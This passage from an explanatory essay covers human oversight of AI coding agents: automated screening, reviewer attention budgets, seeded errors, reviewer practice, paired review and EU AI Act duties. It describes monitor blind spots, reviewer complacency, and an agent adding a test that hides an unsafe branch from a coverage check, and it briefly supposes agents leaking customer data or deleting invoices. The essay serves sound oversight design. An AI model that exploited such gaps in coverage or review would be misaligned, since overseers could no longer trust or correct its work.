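An automated check can examine every action without getting tired, so it should run first and pass on only the actions that need human review. In the experiment on dangerous commands, such a check stopped most of the commands that testers approved. Tests, code analysis and permission rules can do similar screening before a reviewer opens a change.

To decide how many of the remaining requests a person should get, Turan proposes treating attention as a limited budget and setting the threshold for a request by the reviewer's load as well as the action's risk. In Turan's simulation, the best setting depended on how many requests the reviewer could handle before becoming less reliable. With a capacity of 50, it was best to send 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% if the reviewer got everything. With a capacity of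 10, it was best to send 64%, which let 56% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69%.

These percentages aren't targets for a real team. The simulation relied on an assumption about how people tire, and on the hard test cases its monitor could avoid missing dangerous actions only by escalating almost everything. Its reviewers also had no agreed standard of risk. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, and the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe while the "cautious" one labeled only 45 safe. A team would have to agree on what it considers risky before it could ration requests sensibly.

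It would also need a rule for requests that exceed the budget. In the simulation, actions that didn't go to the reviewer ran without approval. That may be acceptable for a change someone can reverse, but an agent about to delete invoices should wait until a person has time to decide.

If agents wait at irreversible steps, few events will need a sound. A sound is useful when damage is under way and grows until somebody responds, for example when an agent is sending customer data to the wrong address. Other alerts can wait for a natural break in the reviewer's work, when interruptions do less harm.

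Screening may only shift a reviewer's complacency from the agent to the check, though, and the reviewer may then read even less. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a similar effect in simulated air traffic control. When automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had been using a higher degree of automation took longer to resolve it themselves than people who had been using a lower degree.

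When harm is rare, people who review a random sample of the actions the check allowed will find very few harmful ones. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that Anthropic's two-stage check screens 100,000 actions. At the rates Anthropic reported, it would allow about 99,500, including 17 harmful ones. A 1% sample would contain 995 actions, and only about one such sample in six would include a harmful one. Reviewers would mostly learn that the check is always right and would start to become complacent.

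### Seeded errors as a routine

Seeded errors avoid this problem because the team knows how many there are. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' work and treating misses as a sign that the overseer needs a break, a different task or more training. Seeding also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers catch them. The software has to block every planted error from release, including those the reviewer misses.

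A few seeded errors are weak evidence of how well one person reviews. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 48% to 85%, compared with 60% to 78% for a team that catches 70 out of 100, ignoring differences between reviewers. A single miss is even weaker evidence. For example, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors when rested and 40% when tired is twice as likely to miss an error when tired, but still misses three in ten when rested. Routine seeding is therefore better for comparing interfaces or noticing a decline across a team than for judging individuals.

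Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure itself. The team should record false alarms too, to discourage reviewers from flagging everything. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. The team should interpret review times cautiously, because time spent was a poor guide to success across tasks in the study of silent defects.

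### Keeping reviewers in practice

If automated checks do most of the work, reviewers get less practice at what they are supposed to judge. One countermeasure is to give some of the work back to reviewers. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. In the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures.

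Some participants then had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. For one group this happened at a fixed time, and for another only if the person had been monitoring poorly. When the automation came back on, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout. For code, the equivalent would be reviewing an occasional change without diagnostics or writing part of a feature by hand. Nobody in the experiment reviewed an agent's work, and the gain may have come from renewed attention rather than better skill.

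More often, adaptive automation takes work away when people are overloaded. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review article, describes operators who controlled an aircraft and a ground vehicle. When they got worse at noticing changes, automation took over part of their work, and their attention improved significantly. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found that it improved performance by roughly 0.35 standard deviations and safety by 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. Handovers triggered by the operator's condition worked best, while those triggered by poor performance were the least consistent and sometimes felt like a punishment.

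The pooled studies can't settle the objection about skill because none measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested manual performance after people had used the automation. One found no significant difference, and the other found a slight decline. Mitchell and colleagues still recommend regular work without AI, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. They base this programme on earlier research and don't test it in their paper.

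### A second person when the stakes justify it

Two people can split a review, with one reading the code while the other reads the log. In the hypothetical test of code review, people who saw only the code found 14 of 20 errors, and the log showed two others, so a pair working this way might find 16.

Using two reviewers takes twice as many hours, and one person with twice the time might do as well by reading the code first and the log afterwards. A second person is most useful when the agent is running live, when a deadline leaves no time to read the code and log in turn, or when an independent judgement matters. The extra hour is easy to justify for a change that exposes customers' invoices, but not for a change to the colour of a button.

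The available evidence on teams comes from flight simulation. In *Always in (partner) action*, a second operator improved performance on tasks that required quick responses, such as monitoring systems and answering radio calls. The paper recommends making both operators responsible for these tasks, so it doesn't support having only one person watch for alerts. A sensible compromise is to divide the reading but send urgent alerts to both people.

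Organisations also have to give these people the power to act. Mitchell and colleagues advise against choosing an overseer who benefits when the work gets approved. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and to give that person time and training. They also recommend securing access to the agent's logs before adopting it, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

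### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and interpret, override, reverse or disregard the system's output. An interface therefore needs at least readable output, visible limits and a way to stop the system. The Act doesn't prescribe a layout or a minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

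An amendment postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that builds an invoice page would not normally count as high-risk.

### The invoice page rebuilt

Under these rules, the reviewer of the invoice page would start with a short plan instead of two full panels. Before the agent begins, they approve the plan and answer one question: who must not be able to use this feature? They write "other customers". The agent works on a separate copy of the code, where it can't delete real invoices, and automated checks run before the reviewer sees its work.

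The code then fills the screen. The log, the plan and the overall risk score stay hidden unless the reviewer asks for them. In the fourth file, a coloured bar appears beside the branch for old e-mail links, with a note that no test runs it. The reviewer's answer stays at the top of the screen. A tone sounds only if the agent does something harmful that it can't undo.

Wickens's formula gives these scores for each display when the reviewer uses it while reading code. As before, the codes are illustrative.

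| Display | Demand | Dimensions shared with reading code | Total | When it competes with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text log | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 8 | Throughout |
| Coloured bar | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 (stage, modality) | 5 | While visible |
| Short note beside the line | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 7 | For a few seconds |
| Log steps for one line | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 8 | Only when opened |
| Tone | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 (stage) | 3 | Rarely |

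The highest possible score is still 8, because reading a log interferes with reading code wherever the log appears, but the interference doesn't last as long. If the reviewer follows the agent live for ten minutes, and spends one of those minutes reading notes and another reading part of the log, the score is 5 for eight minutes, 7 for one and 8 for one, instead of 8 for all ten. Moving the diagnostics closer to the code doesn't lower the score under this formula, although El Iskandarani and colleagues found that including distance in the model improved their predictions.

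The reviewer may still miss the fault when the score is lower. If no test runs 12 of the 40 branches in the six files, the bars narrow the search to those 12, but the reviewer may then skip the other 28.

The bar could also disappear while the fault remained. If the agent added a test in which a customer opens their own invoice through an old link, the coverage tool would count the branch as tested. The reviewer would then have only their own answer, "other customers", as a reason to try the link with someone else's invoice number.
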